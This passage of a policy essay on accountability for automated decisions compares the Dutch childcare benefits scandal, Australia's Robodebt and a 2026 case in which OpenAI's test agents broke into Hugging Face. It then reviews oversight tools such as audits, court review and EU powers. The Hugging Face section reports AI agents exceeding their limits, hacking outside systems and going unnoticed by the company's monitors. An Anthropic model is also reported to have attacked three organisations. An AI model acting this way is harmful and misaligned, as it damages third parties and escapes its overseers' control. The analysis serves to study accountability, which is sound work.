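The benefit of naming an official therefore depends on whether the forum can also question the people above her. She might have written in her notes that she had doubts, that the rules didn't allow her to phone the claimant and that her manager had told her to clear the file by noon. If the ombudsman can only review her decision, he will overturn it and the matter will end there. If he can also summon the manager and the director, he can use her notes to question them.

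## Three failures and who was held to account

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal led the government to resign. Australia's Robodebt scheme led to a Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, which prompted investigations on two continents. The same questions apply to all three cases: what the public knew beforehand, what role human reviewers had, who exposed the failure, which forum judged it, and what consequences followed, for whom and after how long.

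### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, most of them on low incomes, of childcare benefit fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). People from ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. The authority also applied an all-or-nothing rule when it reclaimed money. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid her own €500 share of the childcare bill could have to repay all of it. Many families fell deep into debt.

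From 2013, the authority used software to score applications for risk of inaccuracy, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reported that one factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and that people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores.

Amnesty found that the officials who reviewed these applications received no information about why the software had given a high score. They knew only that something might be wrong with the file. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a family could have to repay a year's money over one missing receipt, so the review could easily make a flag on an honest family look justified.

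The score accounts for only part of the harm. In its FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty itself calls the risk model a small but important aspect of the scandal. A fraud team also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers as a group. The all-or-nothing rule came from the authority's reading of the law, not from any software. Removing nationality from the model would not have fixed either problem.

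Parents knew nothing about the model. They received a letter demanding money, and some who asked for their files got pages of blacked-out text. Many went to court, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. It had the power to overturn the tax authority's decisions but sided with the authority for years.

Several people helped expose the failure. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, noticed that many parents who used the same childcare agency had lost their benefits at the same time. The national ombudsman took up their complaints and in 2017 urged the authority to compensate more than 200 families, but his recommendation wasn't binding and the authority didn't follow it at the time. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept publishing stories, and two members of parliament, Pieter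 Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing ministers for documents.

Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, had reached the same conclusion by 2017, when she told her superiors in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and owed the parents compensation. The memo became public only in 2020.

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in late 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed ministers, civil servants, parliament and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, about three and a half years after the ombudsman's report.

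The resignation was a lighter sanction than it looks, because an election was due two months later, most ministers stayed on as caretakers, and Rutte returned in January 2022 leading a coalition of the same four parties. A few politicians lost more. Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, had already resigned in December 2019. His predecessor, Eric Wiebes, left the cabinet immediately in January 2021. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party.

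The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In April 2022 it imposed a separate fine of €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines moved public money from one part of the state to another, so no official paid anything. Their main value was to establish formally that the tax authority had broken the law. Prosecutors had declined in January 2021 to open a criminal investigation, partly because Dutch law makes the state largely immune from prosecution.

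Compensation has been slow. In December 2020 the government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. By 2025, about 70,000 parents had applied and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, but many were still waiting for a decision on their remaining losses. Sandra Palmen, the lawyer whose memo the authority had ignored, was by then the junior minister in charge of the payments.

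Politicians, who had answered to parliament for the tax authority, were the main people to face visible consequences for the scandal. Nobody stood trial for putting nationality into the model or for sending officials a score without explaining it. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that a similar scandal could happen again.

### Robodebt

The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, recovered supposed overpayments of welfare benefits using no AI, only a calculation that anyone could do on paper.

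Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the software counted A$1,000 of earnings in each of those 13 fortnights.

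Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The software would calculate that she should have received A$100 each fortnight instead of A$550. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people whose earnings hardly change, but it is a particularly bad method for people on benefits, many of whom move in and out of work.

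Under the old process, an official checked for this. When tax records and reported earnings didn't match, the official would usually contact the employer or ask for payslips before raising a debt. The department handled about 20,000 such cases a year. Under Robodebt, the department wrote to the person and left them to prove that the figures were wrong. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from years earlier, the software could calculate the debt from the average. At its height, the scheme started about 20,000 reviews a week.

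Some of the remaining staff saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. But officers like her had no authority to change the calculation.

The scheme was also unlawful. The legislation based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, and an average doesn't establish that. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began.

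The public knew a good deal about Robodebt while it was still running, but did not have the legal advice. The government announced the plan in its 2015 budget as a way to save money. By early 2017, journalists, the #NotMyDebt campaign and the Commonwealth Ombudsman had publicly described the averaging. Almost three years passed between the first wave of complaints and the government's decision to stop relying on averages alone.

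Three forums had a chance to stop the scheme in that time, and each failed for a different reason.

- **The tribunal** ruled against it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided in several cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level and the department didn't appeal, so each ruling helped only one person. The government did not renew Carney's term later that year.
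- **The ombudsman** investigated the scheme in 2017 but received misleading information about its legality. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names Serena Wilson, a senior official in the Department of Social Services, as having misled the ombudsman intentionally.
- **The Federal Court** received a test case from Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, in early 2019. The department cancelled her debt before the court could rule, which left nothing for it to decide.

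A second test case succeeded. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a local government employee. A week earlier it had stopped raising debts from averages alone, and in May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

In a later class action, Justice Bernard Murphy found in June 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. He approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of the refunds, or about A$260 per person if shared equally. He didn't think the evidence then available showed that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

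The government that took office in 2022 set up the Royal Commission, which could compel witnesses and documents. It delivered a report of almost 1,000 pages in July 2023 (The New Daily, 2024). Its evidence about how much senior officials had known allowed the class action's lawyers to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the original sum. Courts had established that the debts were unlawful, but showing who had been warned required an inquiry with access to internal documents.

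In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission also recommended that several bodies investigate individuals. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* lists the federal police, the anti-corruption commission, a legal professional body, department heads and the agency that governs the public service. That last agency found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It couldn't punish those who had left. Those still employed received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but none were dismissed.

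The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) took the longest. In June 2024 it refused to investigate the six people referred to it, arguing that the Royal Commission had already explored their conduct fully. Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, reported a further reason, that the NACC had no power to impose sanctions. The NACC's commissioner had declared a conflict of interest, and the inspector who supervises the NACC ordered a review of whether he had handled it lawfully (Inspector of the NACC, 2025). The inspector concluded that the commissioner hadn't removed himself sufficiently from the decision. The NACC then reconsidered and opened an investigation in April 2025.

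The commission heard more than 40 witnesses and published its findings in March 2026. It found that two of the six, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a general manager in the department that ran the scheme, had intentionally misled colleagues in another department in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, a former prime minister, who had started the scheme as social services minister. It blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

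The commission referred nobody for prosecution. It judged that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because criminal courts can't use key admissions made during its investigation. The inquiry was therefore much better at finding out what happened than at getting anyone punished. Felicity de Somerville, who lost A$11,500 from her bank account to the scheme in 2017, called the outcome "grossly disappointing" in Michael West Media's report of that title (2026).

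Her disappointment is understandable, but the commission did publicly name two people behind the scheme. Withnell had helped to get it approved, and Wilson had helped to protect it from scrutiny. By the time they were named, eleven years had passed since the Cabinet proposal, and both had left the departments involved.

The minister who took the proposal to Cabinet suffered no formal penalty. The Greens, an opposition party, said the scheme's political and bureaucratic "architects" had "walked away scot-free", according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). That is too sweeping a claim about the bureaucrats, but it is fair to say ministers suffered mainly damage to their reputations.

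### The break-in at Hugging Face

The third case concerns the governance of an AI system itself, not decisions about claimants. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Outsiders had almost no way to know about the system beforehand. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so the usual documents about public products didn't cover it. California had some prior oversight. When its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging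 Face hack* (2026), which cites reporting by POLITICO.

Nobody at OpenAI was reviewing the agents' actions one by one. The company relied on monitoring systems to alert its researchers, but the systems failed to do so. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, its staff found evidence that the company was responsible on 20 July, and it admitted this publicly on 21 July.

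The public admission came five days after the victim's announcement, much faster than in the other two cases. It probably helped that the victim, Hugging Face, had security engineers, detailed records and an audience of other technology companies, while the Dutch parents had a letter and a blacked-out file.

OpenAI released its account in stages. On 28 July the company revealed that its models had also compromised accounts on other platforms. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) cited this disclosure in a letter to the company three days later. In a 37-page technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI accepted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Forlini points out that the report left out the instructions researchers had given the agents, which an outsider would want when judging the test's design.

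The same day, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit AI safety organisations, published their own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the terms.

| Term | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Access | Six days at OpenAI's premises, over a thousand unredacted transcripts and conversations with staff |
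| Period | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Outside the scope | Earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Payment | None |

These terms made the investigation useful as evidence about the agents but weak as a way to hold the company to account. The researchers could check what the agents had done during the main week, and they stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had no mandate to ask whether managers had ignored warnings, who had approved the test or whether the fixes would work, and they couldn't impose anything on the company. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI gave an account and outsiders questioned part of it, but any sanction would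 have to come from another body.

METR has called for AI companies to record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* compared OpenAI's terms unfavourably with the access that the National Transportation Safety Board, America's transport accident investigator, gets after a crash, and suggested making such access compulsory after severe incidents. That would also stop the company under investigation from choosing the scope.

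Bodies with legal powers soon joined in. Fifteen American states demanded answers in a joint letter, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena, which a company cannot simply ignore. In September, a Senate subcommittee only invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify about the incident. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he declined. The subcommittee heard instead from outside experts, who could describe the incident but could not be held accountable for it. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

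Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and of misleading people about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes in its practices and make it give up any profits from the risky models. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

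OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and new safeguards. The first point may persuade people that other companies deserve scrutiny too, but it does little to show that OpenAI's own precautions were adequate. If the whole industry knew of the danger, that could even support Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable.

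Bonta's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on what the company later published about weaknesses in its monitoring. This is how transparency is supposed to lead to accountability, but other companies may conclude that they should publish less, unless the law requires them to report incidents anyway. Senator Andy Kim told the September hearing that policymakers don't know how many incidents there are, because companies may never report many of them.

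The law is uncertain. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, thinks negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws may apply, but he expects confusing case law because criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent, which is hard to establish when an autonomous system did the damage. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault, for injuries, deaths and damage to critical infrastructure. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction rather than money. OpenAI calls the case meritless.

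In Europe, the dispute is partly about whether the rules apply. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, after deciding the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises other press reports. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models attacked three organisations during testing. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The opposing argument is that the incidents revealed a failure to assess risks, which the Act does regulate.

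In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, and that fines could reach 3% of annual sales.

Five months after the break-in, OpenAI had faced many questions but no judgment. It had changed its monitoring, and in August it said it would slow the development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The delay is expensive, but OpenAI chose it and can end it. The lawsuits are against the company, not the people who designed or approved the test. A large payment would hurt shareholders, and OpenAI would decide whether it affected any manager.

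### What the cases have in common

People know about these three failures because something went badly wrong and somebody found out. When a reviewer spots a bad rule before launch, or an auditor persuades an agency to drop a tool, there is usually no scandal and often no public record. Readers therefore can't judge from these three cases how often human oversight works.

A collection of scandals can mislead readers about whether human checks work. Suppose 100 schemes have proper human checks and five of them end in scandal, while 20 schemes have no checks and four of them do. Five of the nine scandals then involve schemes with checks. Someone who studied only the scandals might think the checks were useless, even though the scandal rate is 5% with checks and 20% without.

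Failures that nobody discovers are missing too. All three cases happened where journalists, courts and elected representatives could pursue them, and they attracted far more attention than most mistaken decisions do. The cases can still show where a particular chain broke and what eventually repaired it.

In the Netherlands, the ombudsman had the facts and reached a judgment in 2017, but he couldn't make the tax authority act. The highest court could have, but it accepted the rule that was causing much of the harm. The decisive step was getting the information to parliament, which could remove a cabinet. That depended on a few people who persisted for years.

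In Australia, the averaging continued despite publication of the method and a series of correct but private tribunal rulings. It ended when the government faced a case it could no longer win or avoid. The Royal Commission then used its power to demand evidence, which led to larger payments and findings against named officials.

The Hugging Face failure came to light because the victim detected the intrusion and announced it. OpenAI might have discovered its responsibility eventually, but its staff connected the intrusion to their own agents only after the announcement. The later steps, judgment and sanction, are still unfinished.

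In all three cases, blame fell mainly on those above the front-line reviewers, although the idea of the moral crumple zone might suggest that the reviewers would bear most of it. This may be another effect of selection, since a case seldom becomes a national inquiry when everyone accepts that one careless official was at fault. Organisations paid, or may have to pay, much more often than the people who had designed or approved the systems.

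| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public beforehand** | Nothing about the risk model | The plan from 2015 and the averaging by early 2017, but not the legal advice | General safety promises, but nothing about the prototype |
| **Human reviewers** | Checked flagged cases without knowing the reason for the flag | Largely removed, and those left couldn't change the calculation | Relied on monitoring that failed to alert them |
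| **Who exposed it** | A lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists and two members of parliament | Recipients, campaigners, journalists and legal aid lawyers | Hugging Face |
| **Forum that judged it** | Parliament and the data protection authority | The Federal Court, the Royal Commission and the anti-corruption commission | None yet. A California court has the state's lawsuit |
| **Consequences for the organisation** | Fines of €6.45 million, and compensation of at least €30,000 per recognised victim | Refunds, plus settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million | Changes it chose to make. Court orders and fines are possible |
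| **Consequences for designers and approvers** | Ministers resigned, but there were no prosecutions | Findings against senior officials and penalties for a few, but no prosecutions. The minister was cleared of corruption | None from a court or regulator so far |
| **Time taken** | About three and a half years from the ombudsman's report to the cabinet's resignation | More than four years from the start to the court concession, and eleven from the Cabinet proposal to the corruption findings | Five days from the victim's announcement to OpenAI's admission, and four months to California's lawsuit |
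| **Step that did the work** | Getting the facts to a forum that could remove ministers | A court case the government couldn't avoid, then compulsory evidence | Detection and disclosure by the victim |

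## Oversight by institutions with the power to inspect and stop

In the Dutch and Australian cases, a forum with real power acted only after the two governments had wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. Institutional oversight is meant to involve such a forum earlier, ideally before an agency uses the system on anyone.

### Permission before use

Under Green's proposal, the agency first justifies the algorithm and any planned human review in a written report, and the public or an elected body then decides whether to approve it.

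Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, because he thinks greater accuracy wouldn't fix their problems. For other uses, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He considers an algorithm trustworthy only if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, and if outsiders can examine its code and data.

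| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps | People only |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps |

The benefits office uses its tool in two decisions. The first, choosing which claims to check, needs little discretion. Although 70% of the tool's flags are wrong, the 500 claims it flags include 150 frauds, while 500 chosen at random would include only about 10. The tool is therefore useful for choosing claims to check, if the office can show that the tool treats different groups fairly.

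The second decision is whether to stop a payment. An official may have to judge whether a woman moved twice to escape a violent partner. That takes a lot of discretion, and a flag that is usually wrong is poor evidence. In Green's table, people make this kind of decision. The office could hide the scores from its officials and mix some unflagged claims into their pile, so that a claim's presence there was no longer in itself a sign of fraud.

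The office would also have to show that its officials review claims well. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, who are cheap to recruit, and then testing the staff who will use the tool. After launch, the office would keep monitoring these staff, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

Officials at the benefits office could judge old claims whose correct answers the office knows, some with the score and some without. Suppose the office hopes that a new checklist will cut wrongful stops from 20% of honest claims to 15%. It would need about 900 honest claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. At ten minutes a claim, the test would take 300 hours, which is more than the office spends on ordinary reviews in three months. A national agency could easily spare the time, but small councils would probably have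 to share the work.

Green surveyed existing policies and found none that required either a test of people and algorithms together before launch or public approval. He bases the second stage, public approval, on procedures from other fields. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology. A department submits a report, which the council discusses at a public meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how it has dealt with them.

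These procedures give the public very different amounts of power. A council can refuse, but when people comment on a proposed rule, the agency still makes the decision, and a court will mostly check whether it considered their comments properly. The benefits office could therefore receive 2,000 objections, answer them all and go ahead.

An elected body may also approve a bad system. Welfare claimants are an often unpopular minority, and the Australian government announced Robodebt in its budget. A vote makes the office's leaders defend the tool in public, but people who lose the vote still need rights that a court will enforce. Green proposes the full procedure but has no results from an agency that has gone through it.

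### Who can look inside, and who can say no

Several governments already use parts of this approach.

| Arrangement | Who can see what | Who can stop what |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | The agency answers a questionnaire and must publish the result. Outside experts may review systems with a larger impact | The head of the agency must approve systems at the second-highest impact level, and a committee of ministers those at the highest |
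| US federal rule on high-impact AI | Agency staff see the full assessment. The public sees the inventory entry | The agency must stop uses that don't meet the rule, but its chief AI officer can waive requirements |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An auditor sees the data that the employer or supplier provides. The public sees a summary | The city can fine employers for using an unaudited tool, but the law has no limit on how biased an audited tool may be |
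| Dutch courts in the SyRI case | Judges see what the parties give them | A court can set aside legislation that violates human rights treaties |
| European Commission, for general-purpose AI models | The Commission can demand documents and access to the model, including source code | The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and fine its provider |

### Assessments that agencies write themselves

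An impact assessment is a document in which an organisation sets out the harms a system might cause and what it will do about them. In Canada, federal agencies fill in a questionnaire that produces a score and places the system at one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

Good answers about safeguards can lower the score by 15%. A system that scored 55% of the maximum would then drop from the third level to the second, where the directive allows decisions without direct human involvement. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the agency that wants the system also answers the questions about its safeguards.

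*Algorithmic accountability for the public sector*, a 2021 review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, covered more than 40 policies from over 20 governments. It found that agencies mostly used impact assessments for internal self-assessment and hadn't substantially involved the affected communities. Many assessments were never published. Canada requires publication, but only a small fraction of its known automated tools have a published assessment (see the earlier section on registers). The main benefit of the questionnaire may be that agencies drop bad ideas after filling it in, but published assessments can't show how often this happens.

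The US rule is stricter as written. Before using high-impact AI, a federal agency must test it and assess its purpose, data and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Somebody who didn't work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must formally accept the risk. But the reviewer and the chief AI officer, who can waive the requirements, both work for that agency. When the April 2026 deadline arrived, Homeland Security moved some tools into categories with lighter requirements.

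The benefits office could easily comply with such a system. Its director could appoint a colleague from another department to review the tool, and both would know the minister wanted the tool. The review might still find the 350 false alarms, and the official who had to accept the risk might then hesitate to sign. But in Bovens's terms, most of this happens on the actor's side, before any forum has asked a question.

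Many of the policies in the 2021 review were voluntary or rested on executive decrees. The outside bodies it gave as examples also varied in power. The ethics committee that examines the West Midlands Police's projects in England, for instance, can only advise. New York City relies on its own agencies to report the AI tools they use, according to City & State New York's (2026) coverage of a review by the state comptroller, the state's chief auditor.

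### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has banned employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tools.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be sued under others.

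In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested the law by having 155 students spend up to 30 minutes per employer looking for audits and notices, as a job applicant would.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a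 situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

An employer can avoid the audit by saying that a person makes the real decision, a problem similar to the one with Article 22 of the GDPR.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors had told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several auditors also said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

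An employer may have a strong financial reason to keep quiet about a bad ratio. If the city counted one violation a day, the maximum penalty would be $547,500 a year. An employer that put its chance of being caught at one in 50 would then expect to lose at most about $11,000 a year. Publishing the ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case, which would be much more expensive.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected the 116 audits they could find. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies. Some employers had posted each new audit at the same web address, overwriting the previous one.

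They also found that missing data could change the results. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants didn't give their sex, and 10 of them advanced. If those 10 were all men and the other 30 were all women, the true ratio would be about 0.63. This worst case is unlikely, but a reader of the audit can't rule it out.

The comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department in charge. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

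The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It agreed to check audits more thoroughly and to ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, saying it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Because the department mostly waits for complaints and its hotline loses them, it should expect to see little evidence even if non-compliance is widespread.

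Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues had concluded that it does not. If Wright and colleagues are right, better management won't be enough and the city will have to change the law.

Enforcement may now be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff. It covers the department's work in general, so it is weak evidence about enforcement on hiring tools.

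### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court went much further than New York's regulator, although the government had told it very little about SyRI (System Risk Indication). The system let Dutch public bodies combine records on people's work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts to look for possible fraud, and officials could investigate anyone it flagged. Civil rights organisations and a trade union federation sued the state.

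The government wouldn't reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid being flagged. The District Court of The Hague therefore couldn't check how the system worked. In February 2020 it ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation offered too little transparency and too few means of checking the system to justify such an intrusion. They declared that the relevant provisions had no binding effect, and the government didn't appeal.

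The government's secrecy counted against it, whereas in *State v. Loomis* the defendant bore the consequences of being unable to examine COMPAS. The claimants also didn't have to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged, which would have been hard because people weren't told when it flagged them. Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of a general interest. In a country without such a rule, the case might never have reached a judge.

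The court didn't forbid the state to use software against fraud. It also didn't find that SyRI had discriminated, although it saw a risk of discrimination because the authorities had used the system in poorer neighbourhoods. Parliament had approved the SyRI legislation, which had been in force for about six years by the time of the ruling. In 2024 parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

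### The European Commission's powers over AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents from a provider. If those aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market.

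Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, and one with €100 million a fine of up to €15 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access or giving misleading information, which puts it in a very different position from the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in on terms OpenAI had agreed to.

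By early December 2026, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic but had not fined either. Its powers are new, and few organisations know as much about these models as the companies that build them. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company later extended the monitoring's coverage.

The Commission's powers would do little to help someone whose benefit had stopped, because they cover the companies that provide general-purpose models. The AI Act leaves most supervision of the benefits office's use of AI to national authorities.

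### Checking a rule without publishing it

The benefits office has good reason to hide its exact points and cut-off from fraudsters. It could show the rule to an auditor in confidence, but she still wouldn't know whether the office had used it on a particular claim, or had changed it for people it disliked.

Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, offer a solution from cryptography. The office commits itself to a rule in advance and later proves that it applied this rule to each case. At the benefits office, it would work like this:

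1. **Commit to the rule.** Before any claims arrive, the office combines its rule *R* with a long random number *r* and puts both through a hash function *H*, which turns any data into a short string of characters. It publishes the result, *C = H(R, r)*. Nobody can work out the rule from *C*, and the office can't find a different rule that would give the same *C*.
2. **Commit to the claimant's data.** The office does the same with her records *x* and another random number *s*, giving *D = H(x, s)*. It sends her *x* and *s*, so she can check that *D* really contains the records it showed her.
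3. **Apply the rule.** The software calculates the result, *y = R(x)*, and the office tells her what it is.
4. **Prove it.** The office produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the rule hidden in *C*, applied to the records hidden in *D*, gives *y*.
5. **Check the proof.** The claimant, or an organisation helping her, runs a program that accepts or rejects it.

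The random numbers are essential. If the office published a hash of its cut-off alone, a fraudster could hash every number from 1 to 100 and see which one matched. With a long random number included, there are far too many combinations to try.

Because every proof refers to the same *C*, the office can't secretly use a harsher rule for one district. If a court later orders the office to reveal *R* and *r*, the judge can hash them and confirm that *R* was the rule all along.

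Kroll and colleagues also deal with decisions that involve chance, such as a visa lottery. If the office checked some claims at random, it could falsely say that the draw had picked someone it wanted to investigate. To prevent this, it would commit to a secret number in advance and combine it with a public number that it couldn't control or predict, such as the result of a later lottery draw.

A table of points is simple enough for zero-knowledge proofs, but Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, judges that proofs for large language models still take far too much computing power for routine use. He proposes a different method for agencies that want a language model to help score research proposals.

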